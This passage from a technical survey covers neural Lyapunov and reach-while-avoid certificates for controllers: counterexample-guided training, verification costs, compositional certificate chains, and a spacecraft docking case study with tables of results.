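| Ducted fan | 6 | Gradient attack | – | – |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | Trajectories | – | – |

All five training runs on each system passed the check listed. Going from two to four state variables raised the proof time from about 4 seconds to 21 hours. When a proof takes that long, a screen that rejects one candidate in a hundred saves time on average if it takes less than about 13 minutes per candidate, provided that failed proofs take as long as successful ones.

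For the planar quadrotor, the 58-hour proof covered only the thin band where V is between c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.20001. The proof shows that a trajectory starting where V is at most 0.2 never leaves that set, but not that it approaches the resting point. Yang and colleagues had proved the stronger property for a planar quadrotor in 1.1 hours, but in discrete time, where the condition involves no derivatives of V. Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty to products of derivatives, which their verifier cannot bound tightly. Their quadrotor region was about 150,000 times larger than the previous best, but the only evidence for most of it is that an attack found no violation.

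Li and colleagues also removed parts of their training method to see which checks would then fail. Training has two stages. The first estimates the region of attraction, using states from both inside and outside the current estimate. The second removes counterexamples found by gradient attacks. On the cart and the planar quadrotor, the variants performed as follows:

- With both stages, every run passed the trajectory test and the gradient attack. The cart models also passed the proof.
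- With only the first stage, every run passed the trajectory test, but none passed the gradient attack or the proof.
- With only the second stage, no run passed any check.
- With both stages but random training states, no run passed any check. The cart's region of attraction fills less than 1 per cent of the box, so random states almost never land inside it.

The trajectory test caught none of the bad certificates from models trained with only the first stage, and the gradient attack caught all of them. These models' controllers seemed to work, but V did not decrease everywhere it had to.

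The full quadrotor gave a similar result in twelve dimensions. More than a million simulated trajectories converged, which is good evidence for the controller. But longer attacks with more starting points often still found violations, so many of the certificates were false as stated.

### Getting more from each counterexample

Each failed proof attempt takes a long time, so it helps to learn as much as possible from it. Fossil, a software tool for training and proving certificates, calls a full solver in every round of its loop. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *Fossil 2.0*, tested it on 17 problems with ten runs each. For 16 of the problems, verification took more than half of the average running time. On one region-of-attraction problem with three state variables, successful runs averaged 42 seconds, of which training took 0.03 seconds. They limited each run to 25 rounds, or 100 for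 the two kinds of task that need a pair of certificates. All ten runs succeeded on twelve problems, nine on four problems, and seven on an eight-dimensional safety problem.

Edwards and colleagues make Fossil's proof attempts more productive by rounding a candidate's coefficients before verification and by sampling extra points around each counterexample. Rounding helps because training often leaves very small coefficients, around 10⁻⁸, which slow the solver down. It can make a valid candidate invalid or an invalid one valid, but the guarantee is unaffected because the solver checks the rounded function, which is the one Fossil keeps.

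*Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) uses each counterexample to eliminate many candidates at once. Each candidate is a quadratic function V of the state, so at any fixed state its value and rate of change are linear in its coefficients. For example, let V = ax₁² + bx₂², and suppose that at the state (1, 1) the system raises x₁ at rate 1 and lowers x₂ at rate 2. V then changes at rate 2a − 4b, which must be negative. The candidate a = 3, b = 1 fails because its rate is +2. This failure eliminates every candidate with a ≥ 2b from the rest of the search.

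The remaining coefficients form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and each counterexample cuts a piece off it. The next candidate comes from the polytope's analytic centre, a point well away from all its sides, so the next cut removes a substantial part. A formula gives the maximum number of cuts in advance. Within that number, the method either finds a valid function or shows that the set of valid coefficients is too small to contain a ball of a chosen radius. Ordinary counterexample-guided loops have no such guarantee. The method does not carry over directly to neural certificates because their values are not linear in the weights, so a counterexample does not make a flat cut.

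Hsieh and colleagues assume that the system's equations are unknown, but that they can measure how the system moves at any state they choose. They also assume they know a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how much that motion can change per unit of distance between states. They use the measurements and this constant to bound V's rate of change between measured states. On the Van der Pol oscillator, they needed fewer than 500 measurements because they measured densely only where the proof is difficult, while an earlier method had used 9 million on an even grid.

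### Certificates from a language model

In LLM2Cert, published in October 2026, a language model proposes each certificate as a formula, along with a controller if the task needs one. Cao and colleagues screen each proposal on 1,500 initial states, 1,500 unsafe states, and 2,000 states from the rest of the region or its boundary. If a condition fails, the model receives up to five states that violate it and tries again. The model can make at most five proposals within 40 minutes.

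A proposal that survives is split into separate statements to prove. Some go to SMT solvers, programs that search for variable values that satisfy a formula. Here, the formula describes a violation of the statement. Each solver has 30 seconds. The other statements, and any that the solvers leave undecided, go to Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. The language model writes the proofs for Lean.

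One of Cao and colleagues' examples shows why they use both solvers and Lean. A two-variable system must stay out of an unsafe disc, and the model proposed 1 − x₁² − x₂² as the certificate. It passed the screen, and the solvers proved three of the four statements. The fourth contained a cosine, and the only suitable solver timed out. Lean rejected the model's first two proofs of that statement because they used existing theorems incorrectly, then accepted the third.

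On 105 test problems, the full LLM2Cert system verified 81 certificates. It verified 63 when the model had only one proposal and no feedback, 57 with solvers but no Lean, and 60 with Lean but no solvers. None of these comparisons removes the screen, so they do not measure how much time it saves. On the 49 problems that Fossil supports, LLM2Cert verified 38 and Fossil verified 8. However, LLM2Cert's certificates are short formulas, which are much easier to write proofs about than trained networks.

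### Valid certificates that fail the check

A screen that rejects candidates only on confirmed violations never discards a valid certificate. The proof stage can discard one if the surrounding program treats every unfinished proof as a failure, because the solver may run out of time or its bounds may be too loose to show that the certificate is valid.

Cao and colleagues compared SMT solvers and Lean on the 81 certificates that they had already proved valid. The solvers alone verified 59, and the 22 they left undecided were all for systems with non-polynomial equations. Raising the time limit from 30 seconds to 15 minutes per statement verified only one more certificate. Lean alone left 17 undecided, but the two together verified all 81. Where the solvers succeeded, they were much faster, averaging 4 seconds per certificate compared with almost 10 minutes for Lean. It therefore made sense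 to run the solvers first and switch to Lean when they failed, instead of giving them more time.

Hsieh and colleagues' experiments show the same problem. Of their 28 runs, 21 ended with a proof. The other seven did not, although a separate check using the system's equations showed that the last candidate was valid. Six of those runs had reached a limit of 500,000 measurements or four hours. The seventh used a pendulum whose neural controller reacted so abruptly that its Lipschitz constant was around 10,000, compared with 10 to 100 for the other systems in its group. This made the bounds between measurements too loose. Yang and colleagues try to prevent this by penalizing large weights during training, which tends to lower the networks' Lipschitz constants and makes the final proof easier.

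Wrongly rejecting valid candidates increases the time needed to find a certificate. In the earlier illustration, it took ten attempts on average to reach a valid candidate. If the proof stage wrongly rejects a quarter of valid candidates, it takes more than thirteen attempts on average to get one accepted, and the expected total time rises from 10,180 seconds to about 13,600.

Spurious counterexamples from solvers such as dReal can also keep a training loop from ending. If the condition already holds at the returned state, that state adds no penalty to the loss, so retraining may change little and the solver may return a similar state again. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that their loop may therefore never end even when the candidate is valid. A simple remedy is to evaluate the condition at each returned state, as Hsieh and colleagues do. If V fails to decrease there, they reject the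 candidate. Otherwise they keep it and add the measurement, which tightens the bounds nearby. Cao and colleagues likewise treat dReal's approximate counterexamples as undecided and pass the statement to Lean.

Trajectory tests can also reject valid candidates. Li and colleagues warn that a simulation with too large a time step can make a converging trajectory appear not to converge.

### Repairing a candidate instead of discarding it

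A candidate with a real counterexample can sometimes be repaired, most easily by claiming less about it. Yang and colleagues search for the largest threshold at which their verifier accepts the certificate, halving the range of possible values with each trial. Each trial needs its own proof, so narrowing the range to 1 per cent of its original width takes seven proofs.

Li and colleagues avoid the repeated proofs by adjusting the claim while the verifier runs. The verifier splits the region into boxes and searches for a counterexample in the unproved box with the worst bound. A small box is easier to search than the whole region, so this often finds violations that training missed. The verifier then raises c₁ or lowers c₂ just enough to exclude the violation. Boxes already proved stay proved because the new band lies inside the old one. The proof fails if the two thresholds meet.

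A reach-while-avoid task limits this kind of repair, because the safe region must still contain every initial state. In the line example with the narrow spike, lowering β from 4 to 2.5 excludes all the states where the decrease condition fails. But the repaired certificate is valid only for starting positions up to 2, and the task requires positions up to 4. Lowering β works only when every state where the decrease condition fails has a higher value of V than every initial state.

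When a check finds a counterexample, the usual repair is to add it to the training data and continue training from the current weights. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that this works only if the candidate is already close to valid. When they skipped the first of their two training stages, new counterexamples accumulated faster than training could remove them. After a good first stage, the same procedure succeeded in every cart run. Li and colleagues also penalize large changes to V during the second stage, so that fixing one violation does not undo the shape learned in the first.

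When a candidate is a formula and new coefficients cannot remove the violation, Cao and colleagues instruct their language model to change the form of the expression. If a proof fails without a counterexample, they keep the certificate and repair the proof. They tested proof repair on 26 statements whose first Lean proof had failed. The model repaired one proof when told only that the proof had failed, 17 when given Lean's raw error messages, and 21 when given sorted errors and suggestions of relevant theorems.

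## How does a chain of certificates prove one large task?

When a task includes distant starting points, a single certificate has to hold over a large region. A compositional certificate divides that region among several certificates, each with its own controller. The certificate nearest the goal proves that its controller reaches the goal. Each of the others proves that its controller reaches either the goal or the safe region of the next certificate closer to the goal, whose controller then takes over.

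### Controllers in sequence

The idea comes from robotics. *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors* (Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek, 1999) describes a robot arm with a flat paddle that had to juggle a thrown ball, knock it over a thin beam and bring it to rest at a chosen spot. None of the robot's existing controllers could do all of this alone. Each controller had a goal and a domain, the set of states from which it brings the ball to that goal without hitting an obstacle. One controller "prepares" another if its goal lies inside the other's domain.

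The sequence starts with the controller whose goal is the final goal, then adds the controllers that prepare it, then the controllers that prepare those, and so on. While the robot runs, it tests the controllers' domains in that order and uses the first controller whose domain contains the ball's current state. The combined controller works from every state in any of the domains. It stores no plan, so if someone deflects the ball into a different domain, the robot switches to that domain's controller.

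This argument requires correct domains. Burridge and colleagues had no formula for the domains, so they estimated them from simulations and experiments. With 11 controllers, the robot succeeded on 49 of 60 carefully introduced balls. It lost five at the beam and six while switching from catching the ball to holding it on the paddle. After they shrank the catching domain and added backup controllers whose domains they could not show to be safe, the robot succeeded on 57 of 60.

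Roboticists often call such a controller a funnel, because it brings a wide set of starting states to a narrow set of final ones. Tedrake, Manchester and colleagues (2009), in *LQR-Trees*, considered the difficulty of finding each funnel's mouth to be the main weakness of the earlier method. They computed the funnels with Lyapunov functions and sum-of-squares optimization, and grew a tree of them backwards from the goal:

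1. Design a controller that holds the system at the goal, and compute a region from which it works.
2. Pick a random state. If an existing funnel contains it, discard it and pick another.
3. Search for a trajectory from that state to any point on the tree. If the search fails, discard the state for now.
4. Design a controller that follows the trajectory, compute a funnel around it that ends inside the existing one, and add it to the tree.

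Tedrake and colleagues tested this on a pendulum that had to swing up and balance with a limited motor. After 13 branches, the funnels contained all 1,000 random test states. A well-tuned planner that stored trajectories without funnels needed 5,600 nodes. They also proved that, under assumptions about the system and the trajectory search, the funnels eventually fill the set of states that can reach the goal, with probability one. However, they approximated the pendulum's equations with polynomials and did not bound the error, so the individual funnels were not strict proofs for the original equations.

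In *Invariant Funnels around Trajectories using Sum-of-Squares Programming*, Tobenkin, Manchester and Tedrake (2010) gave an exact method for systems with polynomial equations, and a faster one that checks the funnel only at sampled times and is not always exact. Larger funnels mean fewer branches, and Majumdar, Ahmadi and Tedrake designed controllers to make the funnel as large as possible. In *Multi-Query Feedback Motion Planning with LQR-Roadmaps*, Majumdar, Tobenkin and Tedrake computed a network of funnels in advance for tasks whose goals and constraints become fully known only when the robot runs.

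### The compositional certificate

Mandal and colleagues build a similar sequence from neural controllers and certificates. They number the stages from 0, the one nearest the goal, to n − 1. Stage i has a controller πᵢ and a certificate Vᵢ with thresholds αᵢ, βᵢ and εᵢ. Together these solve a reach-while-avoid task with initial set Iᵢ, goal Gᵢ and unsafe set Uᵢ. If the whole task has initial set I, goal G and unsafe set U, the stages must satisfy these conditions:

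- The initial sets grow: I₀ ⊆ I₁ ⊆ … ⊆ Iₙ₋₁ = I.
- The unsafe sets shrink: U₀ ⊇ U₁ ⊇ … ⊇ Uₙ₋₁ = U.
- Stage 0 aims at the final goal: G₀ = G.
- Each later stage aims at the safe region of the stage before it or at the final goal: Gᵢ = {x outside Uᵢ₋₁ with Vᵢ₋₁(x) ≤ βᵢ₋₁} ∪ G.

At least one of the initial and unsafe sets must change from each stage to the next.

The early stages treat some states as unsafe even though the real task permits them. This makes their controllers' task stricter but keeps the proofs small, because the verifier of a filtered certificate only has to check the decrease condition at states outside Uᵢ.

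Mandal and colleagues build the chain as follows:

1. Choose an initial set I₀ inside I and an unsafe set U₀ that contains U but overlaps neither I₀ nor G.
2. Train and verify π₀ and V₀ for the goal G, using the counterexample-guided loop.
3. If the newest stage's initial set is I and its unsafe set is U, stop.
4. Otherwise choose a larger initial set, a smaller unsafe set or both for the next stage.
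5. Define that stage's goal from the newest certificate, whose weights no longer change.
6. Train and verify a new controller and certificate for this goal, then return to step 3.

Each goal depends on the trained weights of the previous certificate, so the stages have to be trained in order. Later training never alters a finished stage, so its proof remains valid. If stage 3 fails, only stage 3 needs another attempt.

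### Which controller acts

The meta-controller chooses between the controllers while the system runs. It works as follows:

1. If the starting state is in G, stop.
2. Otherwise find the smallest i for which the starting state is in Iᵢ.
3. Apply πᵢ until the state is in Gᵢ.
4. If the state is in G, stop. Otherwise lower i by one and return to step 3.

When i decreases, the state is sometimes already in the next stage's goal. Step 3 then takes no time, and the meta-controller moves on to the stage after that.

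The switch must happen as soon as the state enters Gᵢ, because Vᵢ's guarantee ends there and the next certificate's begins. The final goal is the only one where what happens after arrival is left open.

### Why the chain reaches the goal

The proof shows by induction on the stage number i that, from any state outside Uᵢ with Vᵢ at most βᵢ, the meta-controller brings the system to G in finitely many steps without entering U.

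For stage 0, this is the ordinary guarantee of a single certificate. Controller π₀ reaches G and avoids U₀, which contains U.

Now take a later stage i and suppose the claim holds for stage i − 1. If the state is not yet in Gᵢ, the certificate Vᵢ guarantees that πᵢ brings it there in finitely many steps. On the way, the system avoids Uᵢ and therefore U. Once the state is in Gᵢ, either it is also in G and the task is complete, or it lies outside Uᵢ₋₁ and Vᵢ₋₁ is at most βᵢ₋₁. In the second case, the claim for stage i − 1 covers the rest of the trajectory.

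Every starting state of the whole task belongs to some Iᵢ, so it is either already in Gᵢ or in the safe region of stage i, and the claim applies. The stage number can fall at most n − 1 times, and each stage has its own bound on the number of steps, so the whole trajectory takes at most the sum of these bounds.

The same conditions support a rule without memory, like the juggling robot's. At each step, this rule uses the lowest-numbered stage whose safe region contains the state. Without disturbances, the stage number never rises. While it stays at i, Vᵢ falls by at least εᵢ per step, so the number must eventually fall or the state must reach G. The rule can require several certificate evaluations per step, but it recovers from any disturbance that leaves the state in some stage's safe region. Tedrake and colleagues avoided continual reselection in their trees because it can cause chattering,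 or rapid switching between controllers. This rule cannot cause chattering as long as the model is exact, because the stage number never rises.

### Why the intermediate goal excludes the earlier unsafe set

For an unfiltered certificate, the words "outside Uᵢ₋₁" in the definition of Gᵢ make no difference, because Vᵢ₋₁ is at least αᵢ₋₁ on Uᵢ₋₁, and αᵢ₋₁ is greater than βᵢ₋₁. They matter for a filtered certificate because the verifier analyzes the network, whose output on unsafe states can be anything.

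The filtered example in the second section used the network N(x) = |x| − 2·max(0, |x| − 6), with β = 4 and unsafe states from |x| = 5 outwards. The network's output is at most 4 near the goal and also at every state with |x| ≥ 8. Suppose a later stage has starting positions up to 9.5 and treats only |x| ≥ 10 as unsafe. If its goal were only "N(x) ≤ 4", a start at x = 9 would already count as having reached the goal. The meta-controller would then switch to the earlier controller, which has no guarantee at x = 9. Also testing that the state is outside the earlier unsafe set prevents this and takes only a few comparisons.

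The definition adds the final goal G for a similar reason. The network's output is also unrestricted in G, so it may exceed β at states where the task is already complete.

### The example in two stages

Two stages can prove the example on a line, both with the original controller, which moves x towards zero by up to 0.5 per step:

- Stage 0 has the initial set |x| ≤ 2, the unsafe set |x| ≥ 3 and the goal |x| ≤ 0.5. Its certificate is V₀ = |x|, with β₀ = 2, α₀ = 3 and ε₀ = 0.5.
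- Stage 1 has the initial set |x| ≤ 4 and the unsafe set |x| ≥ 5. Its goal is the safe region of stage 0, which is |x| ≤ 2. Its certificate is V₁ = |x|, with β₁ = 4, α₁ = 5 and ε₁ = 0.5.

Stage 1's certificate needs to decrease only where 2 < |x| ≤ 4. From x = 4, the stage 1 controller takes four steps to reach 2, passing through 3.5, 3 and 2.5. Stage 0's controller then takes three more to reach 0.5, passing through 1.5 and 1. The total is seven steps, the same as with one certificate.

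If V₁ is filtered, its network can take any values where |x| ≤ 2. For example, a narrow spike at 1.55 would not affect verification. A step from 2.05 lands on the spike, but the verifier does not require a decrease because the step ends in the stage's goal.

The stages can also use different controllers. Suppose stage 1 uses a coarse controller that always moves x by 2 towards zero, even if it overshoots. This controller cannot solve the whole task, because from 2.9 it moves to 0.9 and then alternates between −1.1 and 0.9 forever without reaching the goal. But from any state with 2 < |x| ≤ 4, it reaches |x| ≤ 2 in one step, which is all that stage 1 requires. If stage 0 keeps the original controller, reaching the goal from 4 takes four steps instead of seven.

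### Where the saving comes from

The verifier has to check the same total region whether or not the example is split into stages. With boxes of width 0.1, a single certificate needs 70 boxes, and the two stages also need 70 in total, 30 for stage 0 and 40 for stage 1. The benefit has to come from making each stage easier to train or to prove.

A chain can save time partly because a flaw affects only one stage. Suppose a task has two halves, and each half takes one hour per round of training and attempted proof, with a 1/4 chance of producing a valid result. A single certificate must be valid on both halves in the same round. If the halves are independent, this happens in one round out of 16, and each round takes two hours, so the expected time is 32 hours. A chain can finish one half before starting the other, which takes four hours per half on average, or eight in total. In a real counterexample-guided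 loop, later rounds build on earlier ones, so this example illustrates the mechanism but not the likely size of the saving.

Each network also represents a simpler function. A small network that cannot satisfy the conditions over the whole region may satisfy them over one ring around the previous stage's safe region.

The chain also makes training harder when much of a new stage's initial set already lies in its goal. When the starting positions grow from a square reaching 4 metres from the centre to one reaching 5 metres, the old square covers 64 per cent of the new one's area. Samples from the goal don't train a filtered certificate's network to satisfy the initial condition. If training has too few samples from the remaining initial states, the network can avoid the decrease penalty by assigning those states values above βᵢ. Mandal and colleagues therefore look for states in Iᵢ that are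 outside Gᵢ, and add them and some of their neighbours to the training data.

### How many earlier networks to include

The intermediate goal contains only the previous stage's safe region and the final goal, so it can omit states that even earlier stages could handle. Suppose the two-stage example had a third stage, stage 2. Its goal would consist of the states with |x| < 5 where stage 1's network is at most 4, together with |x| ≤ 0.5. But stage 1's network can take any value where |x| ≤ 2, because that region is stage 1's own goal. If its output is 6 at x = 1, then x = 1 is not part of stage 2's goal, even though stage 0 can bring the system from there to the final goal. If x = 1 lies in stage 2's safe region, stage 2's certificate has to decrease there as well.

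Mandal and colleagues describe a larger goal that removes these holes:

Gᵢ = {x outside Uᵢ₋₁ with Vᵢ₋₁(x) ≤ βᵢ₋₁} ∪ Gᵢ₋₁.

This set includes the goals of all earlier stages, so there is less left to prove at each new stage. However, testing whether a state is in the set requires every earlier certificate network, so the verifier has to analyze them all.

The query grows quickly for the docking networks. The decrease condition of a single filtered certificate involves 160 ReLUs. From stage 1 onwards, the verifier must also determine whether x and the next state x' are in the intermediate goal. With the simpler definition of that goal, this adds two copies of the previous certificate network, for a total of 280 ReLUs if everything goes into one query. With the larger goal, the last stage of a five-stage chain needs two copies of each of the four earlier networks, for a total of 640. Mandal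 and colleagues used the simpler definition because they judged that the larger goal would take too much computation, especially to verify.

Even with the simpler goal, each later stage has a larger query than a single certificate would. A chain is faster only if the smaller region and easier training save more time than the extra networks add.

### Choosing the nested sets

The algorithm does not determine how much to enlarge the initial set or shrink the unsafe set at each stage. Mandal and colleagues leave good general rules for this to future work. A small enlargement makes the next stage easier, but the chain then needs more stages, each with its own training and proof. If the enlargement is large, the loop may not be able to finish the next stage in the available time.

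Burridge and colleagues also arranged their controllers by hand. The LQR-tree algorithm chooses where to add controllers automatically, by sampling states that no funnel covers yet. A similar method could in principle suggest where to extend a neural chain, but each LQR-tree branch follows one trajectory with a simple linear controller, while a neural stage has to handle a whole initial set. The designer cannot know before training whether one stage can cover a given set.

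### Splitting a task by mode

Nested sets suit a task with one goal and starting points at increasing distances from it. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) instead divides a task by mode of operation. The system is a simulated racing car that has to drive around a track without touching the walls. Each of the track's five kinds of segment is a mode: straights, left and right turns of 90 degrees, and left and right turns of 120 degrees.

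The method follows a standard way of proving programs correct, in which each part of a program has a precondition and a postcondition. Here, each mode has a pre-region, where the car enters the segment, and a post-region, where it leaves. The proof has two parts:

- From every state in a mode's pre-region, the car reaches the mode's post-region without touching a wall.
- Every transition out of a post-region leads into the pre-region of the segment that follows.

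If both hold, the car can safely drive any sequence of these segments, however long. The segments can come in any order and can repeat, so there is no final goal and no stage number that falls towards zero. The car is instead guaranteed to complete each segment and enter the next.

The car's only input is a laser scan of 21 distances to the walls, so it has to infer which segment it is in. Ivanov and colleagues trained additional networks to predict the segment, but the predictions are sometimes wrong, particularly when a turn is far away. The verifier therefore analyzes these networks together with all the controllers, and the proof covers cases where the car temporarily uses the wrong controller.

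An algorithm uses simulations to find the pre- and post-regions. It represents each region as a box and enlarges the box when a trajectory that should end inside it ends outside. The attempt fails if enlarging a box would include a state known to lead to a crash. All five modes share a pre-region that is 8 centimetres wide and 24 centimetres long, with headings that span about a third of a degree. Because the algorithm fixes the boxes before verification, the proofs for different modes can run in parallel. In the chain of Mandal and colleagues, each stage can start only after the previous stage's certificate has been trained.

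Ivanov and colleagues verify the turns without certificates, by computing bounds on all the states the car can reach during a segment. These bounds loosen with each step, so short segments keep them usable. For straights, which can be arbitrarily long, they prove that the car keeps returning to a particular set of headings and positions across the track as it moves forward.

The proofs for the four turns still took about 36,500 hours of computation, spread over an 80-core machine. Ivanov and colleagues divided the pre-region for each turn into 1,000 pieces, and the average time per piece ranged from 5.8 to 12.2 hours, depending on the turn.

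Most of this came from uncertainty about when the car switches modes. The controller acts ten times a second, and the car travels up to 24 centimetres between actions, so the switch may come that far into the new segment. When Ivanov and colleagues ignored this delay, 20 pieces per turn were enough, and the total fell by a factor of 175, to about 208 hours. The chain of Mandal and colleagues avoids this problem because its model is in discrete time, so the controller changes at the same step as the state enters a goal.

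Dividing the task also made training easier. Ivanov and colleagues trained single controllers with up to 256 units in each of two layers on one complete track, but none finished a lap safely. They then trained a separate controller for each of the two right turns, with 64 units per layer. They mirrored these controllers for the left turns and used the 90-degree one on straights. With the mode predictor, these smaller networks completed the same track. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that a larger single network or a different reward might also have succeeded.

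## What did the spacecraft docking study find?

Mandal and colleagues tested filtering and composition on a single problem, in which a small spacecraft, the deputy, must dock with another, the chief. A team at the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed the problem as one of several docking benchmarks for reinforcement learning (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, 2025).

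### The docking task

The chief sits at the origin of a coordinate system that moves with it around the Earth. The deputy's state has four coordinates: its position (x, y) and its velocity (v_x, v_y), both relative to the chief. The controller chooses two thrusts, F_x and F_y, each between −1 and 1 newton. The deputy's mass m is 12 kilograms, and the chief circles the Earth at a rate n of 0.001027 radians per second. The deputy's accelerations are

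a_x = 2n·v_y + 3n²·x + F_x/m

a_y = −2n·v_x + F_y/m

These are the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a linear approximation for two spacecraft that are close together. For a fixed time step, their exact solution gives the next state as a linear function of the current state and the thrusts. The verifier can therefore treat the physics as another linear layer of the network.

Orbital effects are tiny at the distances in the study. At 10 metres and 0.2 metres per second, the terms containing n add up to less than 0.0005 m/s², while full thrust along one axis gives 0.083 m/s². Without thrust, the deputy drifts at an almost constant velocity, so it needs its thrusters to slow down.

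At a distance of d metres, the deputy's speed must not exceed 0.2 + 2n·d metres per second. The 0.2 matches the docking rule in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), where moving faster than that inside the docking region counts as a crash. The limit is 0.21 metres per second at 5 metres and about 0.5 at 150 metres. The deputy can easily break this limit. With the one-second time step that Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) give for this task in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, a deputy that starts at rest 5 metres away exceeds the limit after three steps of full thrust along one axis, or two steps along both.

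The deputy starts at rest in a square around the chief and has to reach a docking square with sides of 0.7 metres. Mandal and colleagues write [−a, a] for the starting square in which x and y both lie between −a and a metres. They also count every position outside [−(a+1), a+1] as unsafe, though nothing dangerous happens there. This limit and the speed limit together bound the set of states that the verifier has to check.

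Earlier work on the benchmark focused on the speed limit. The goal in *POLAR-Express* (2023) was to prove that the spacecraft obeys the limit for 120 steps, from starting positions in a square two metres wide and a fixed starting velocity. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) bounded the quantities in the speed limit for four starting sets. Mandal and colleagues wanted to prove that the spacecraft both obeys the limit and arrives, without fixing the number of steps.

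### Changes that made verification feasible

Before training any certificates, Mandal and colleagues changed the benchmark's controller and its training:

| | Original benchmark | Docking study |
|---|---|---|
| Starting distance in training | 150 m | 5 m |
| Docking radius in training | 0.5 m | 0.25 m |
| Hidden layers | 2 layers of 256 units | 2 layers of 20 units |
| Activation function | tanh | ReLU |
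| Inputs | Position, velocity, speed, speed limit | Position, velocity |
| Distance used in the reward | Straight-line | Manhattan, \|x\| + \|y\| |

The smaller layers reduce the number of weights between them from 65,536 to 400. The switch to ReLUs makes the network piecewise linear, as the group's verifier, Marabou, requires. The controller can no longer take speed and the speed limit as inputs because they are nonlinear functions of the state. It therefore has no direct measure of how close it is to the limit, and the later training with a certificate has to teach it to stay below. The smaller docking radius in training makes the controller aim well inside the region the proof covers.

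The new reward for approaching the chief is the increase, from one step to the next, in

2·2^(−d/5) + 2·2^(−d/0.5),

where d is the Manhattan distance in metres. The first term doubles with every 5 metres of approach and the second with every half metre. Moving from 5 metres to 4.5 earns about 0.07, while the last half metre earns 1.13, so the controller gains most by finishing the approach instead of circling nearby. The original rewards for docking, for obeying the speed limit and for using little thrust stayed in place.

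With these changes, the proofs apply to a new, much smaller controller that works near the chief, not to the benchmark's original controller.

### Docking was easy and safety erratic

Mandal and colleagues first trained controllers of several sizes by ordinary reinforcement learning, without certificates, and simulated 4,000 flights with each size. The flights started at rest from random positions in [−10, 10] and lasted at most 2,000 steps.

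| Hidden layers | Flights within the speed limit | Flights that docked | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 4 | 100% | 10% | 1,821 |
| 2 × 8 | 11% | 100% | 389 |
| 2 × 16 | 30% | 100% | 50 |
| 2 × 32 | 5% | 100% | 59 |
| 2 × 64 | 100% | 100% | 55 |
| 4 × 64 | 100% | 99% | 58 |
| 2 × 200 | 92% | 100% | 51 |

Every network with at least eight units per layer nearly always docked. Safety did not improve steadily with size. A network with two layers of 32 units obeyed the limit in only 5 per cent of flights, and one with two layers of 200 obeyed it less often than one with two layers of 64. The smallest network was safe but rarely docked. The table seems to describe one trained network of each size, so some of the differences may come from chance variation in training.

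The network with two layers of 64 units appears to have had no failures, but even 4,000 safe flights out of 4,000 would be consistent with a failure rate as high as one in 1,300, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

### Why k-induction and grids struggled

*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* describes how the group also tried to prove docking without certificates. One attempt used k-induction, which can prove arrival if some quantity that cannot fall forever is always lower k steps later. The obvious quantity is the distance to the chief.

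The group began with polar coordinates, in which the straight-line distance is a state variable. They trained a controller that used these coordinates, but the equations of motion became highly nonlinear, and the piecewise linear approximations were too complex to verify. They returned to x and y coordinates and used the Manhattan distance instead.

The deputy's Manhattan distance to the chief does not always fall, because the deputy sometimes has to brake or turn first. The researchers therefore tried to prove a weaker property: from every state, either the Manhattan distance or the sum |v_x| + |v_y| is lower by at least a fixed amount k steps later. If this holds, the deputy must at some point move towards the chief. Otherwise |v_x| + |v_y| would keep falling until it was negative, which is impossible for a sum of absolute values.

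In one counterexample from the benchmark's original controller, the deputy started about 0.7 metres from the chief, almost at rest, and moved steadily away for many steps before turning around. Mandal and colleagues found that counterexamples clustered in cone-shaped areas where the deputy was already close to the chief in one coordinate and needed elaborate manoeuvres to correct the other.

The group then checked the smaller, retrained controller for positions in [−25, 25] and velocities of up to 0.2 metres per second along each axis. They began with 25 regions and split any region where the verifier timed out, ending with 71. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* reports that the property held in all of them, with a median k of 3. The median proof took less than two seconds and the longest took 72 minutes. Regions near the dock needed the most splitting and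 the most time.

This result covers a larger area than any of the certificates below, but it proves much less. It doesn't address the speed limit, and it doesn't guarantee docking. A deputy that swung back and forth past the chief without ever docking would satisfy the property, because it would get closer on the way in and slow down on the way out. To rule this out, the group would also have had to prove that a deputy moving towards the chief keeps getting closer, which they left to future work.

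Another attempt divided the state space into a grid of cells. For each cell, the verifier determined which neighbouring cells the deputy could reach in one step. If no path through the cells formed a loop or left the grid, the deputy would have to reach the dock. But the group found loops, which got longer when they made the cells smaller. Every cell also had a path that led off the grid.

Many of these paths match no real flight. Suppose one state in cell A leads to cell B, and a different state in B leads to cell C. The grid then contains the path from A through B to C, even if no single flight follows it. In one such path, the deputy heads towards the dock through three cells, then its velocity in the y direction changes sign and it drifts away. The problem was worst at velocities near zero, where a small difference determines which way the deputy goes next.

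The group also tried to compute sets of reachable states, forwards from the starting region and backwards from the dock. They could not find a forward sequence of sets that ended inside the dock, and they had trouble computing large enough backward sets.

All these methods require someone to choose a distance or a division of space in advance. A certificate replaces the distance with a learned function, whose value can decrease at every step even while the deputy brakes or turns.

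### Filtered against unfiltered certificates

Mandal and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered certificates on five starting squares. They did five runs of each kind per square, with a limit of 12 hours per run. The mean times include only the runs that produced a proof.

| Starting square | Unfiltered: proofs | Unfiltered: mean time | Filtered: proofs | Filtered: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
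| [−1, 1] | 1 of 5 | 3.0 hours | 5 of 5 | 1.4 hours |
| [−2, 2] | 0 of 5 | – | 5 of 5 | 1.9 hours |
| [−3, 3] | 0 of 5 | – | 2 of 5 | 1.8 hours |
| [−4, 4] | 0 of 5 | – | 0 of 5 | – |
| [−5, 5] | 0 of 5 | – | 0 of 5 | – |

On the three smallest squares, filtered certificates succeeded in 12 of 15 runs and unfiltered ones in 1 of 15. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, although five runs per square give only a rough estimate of its size.

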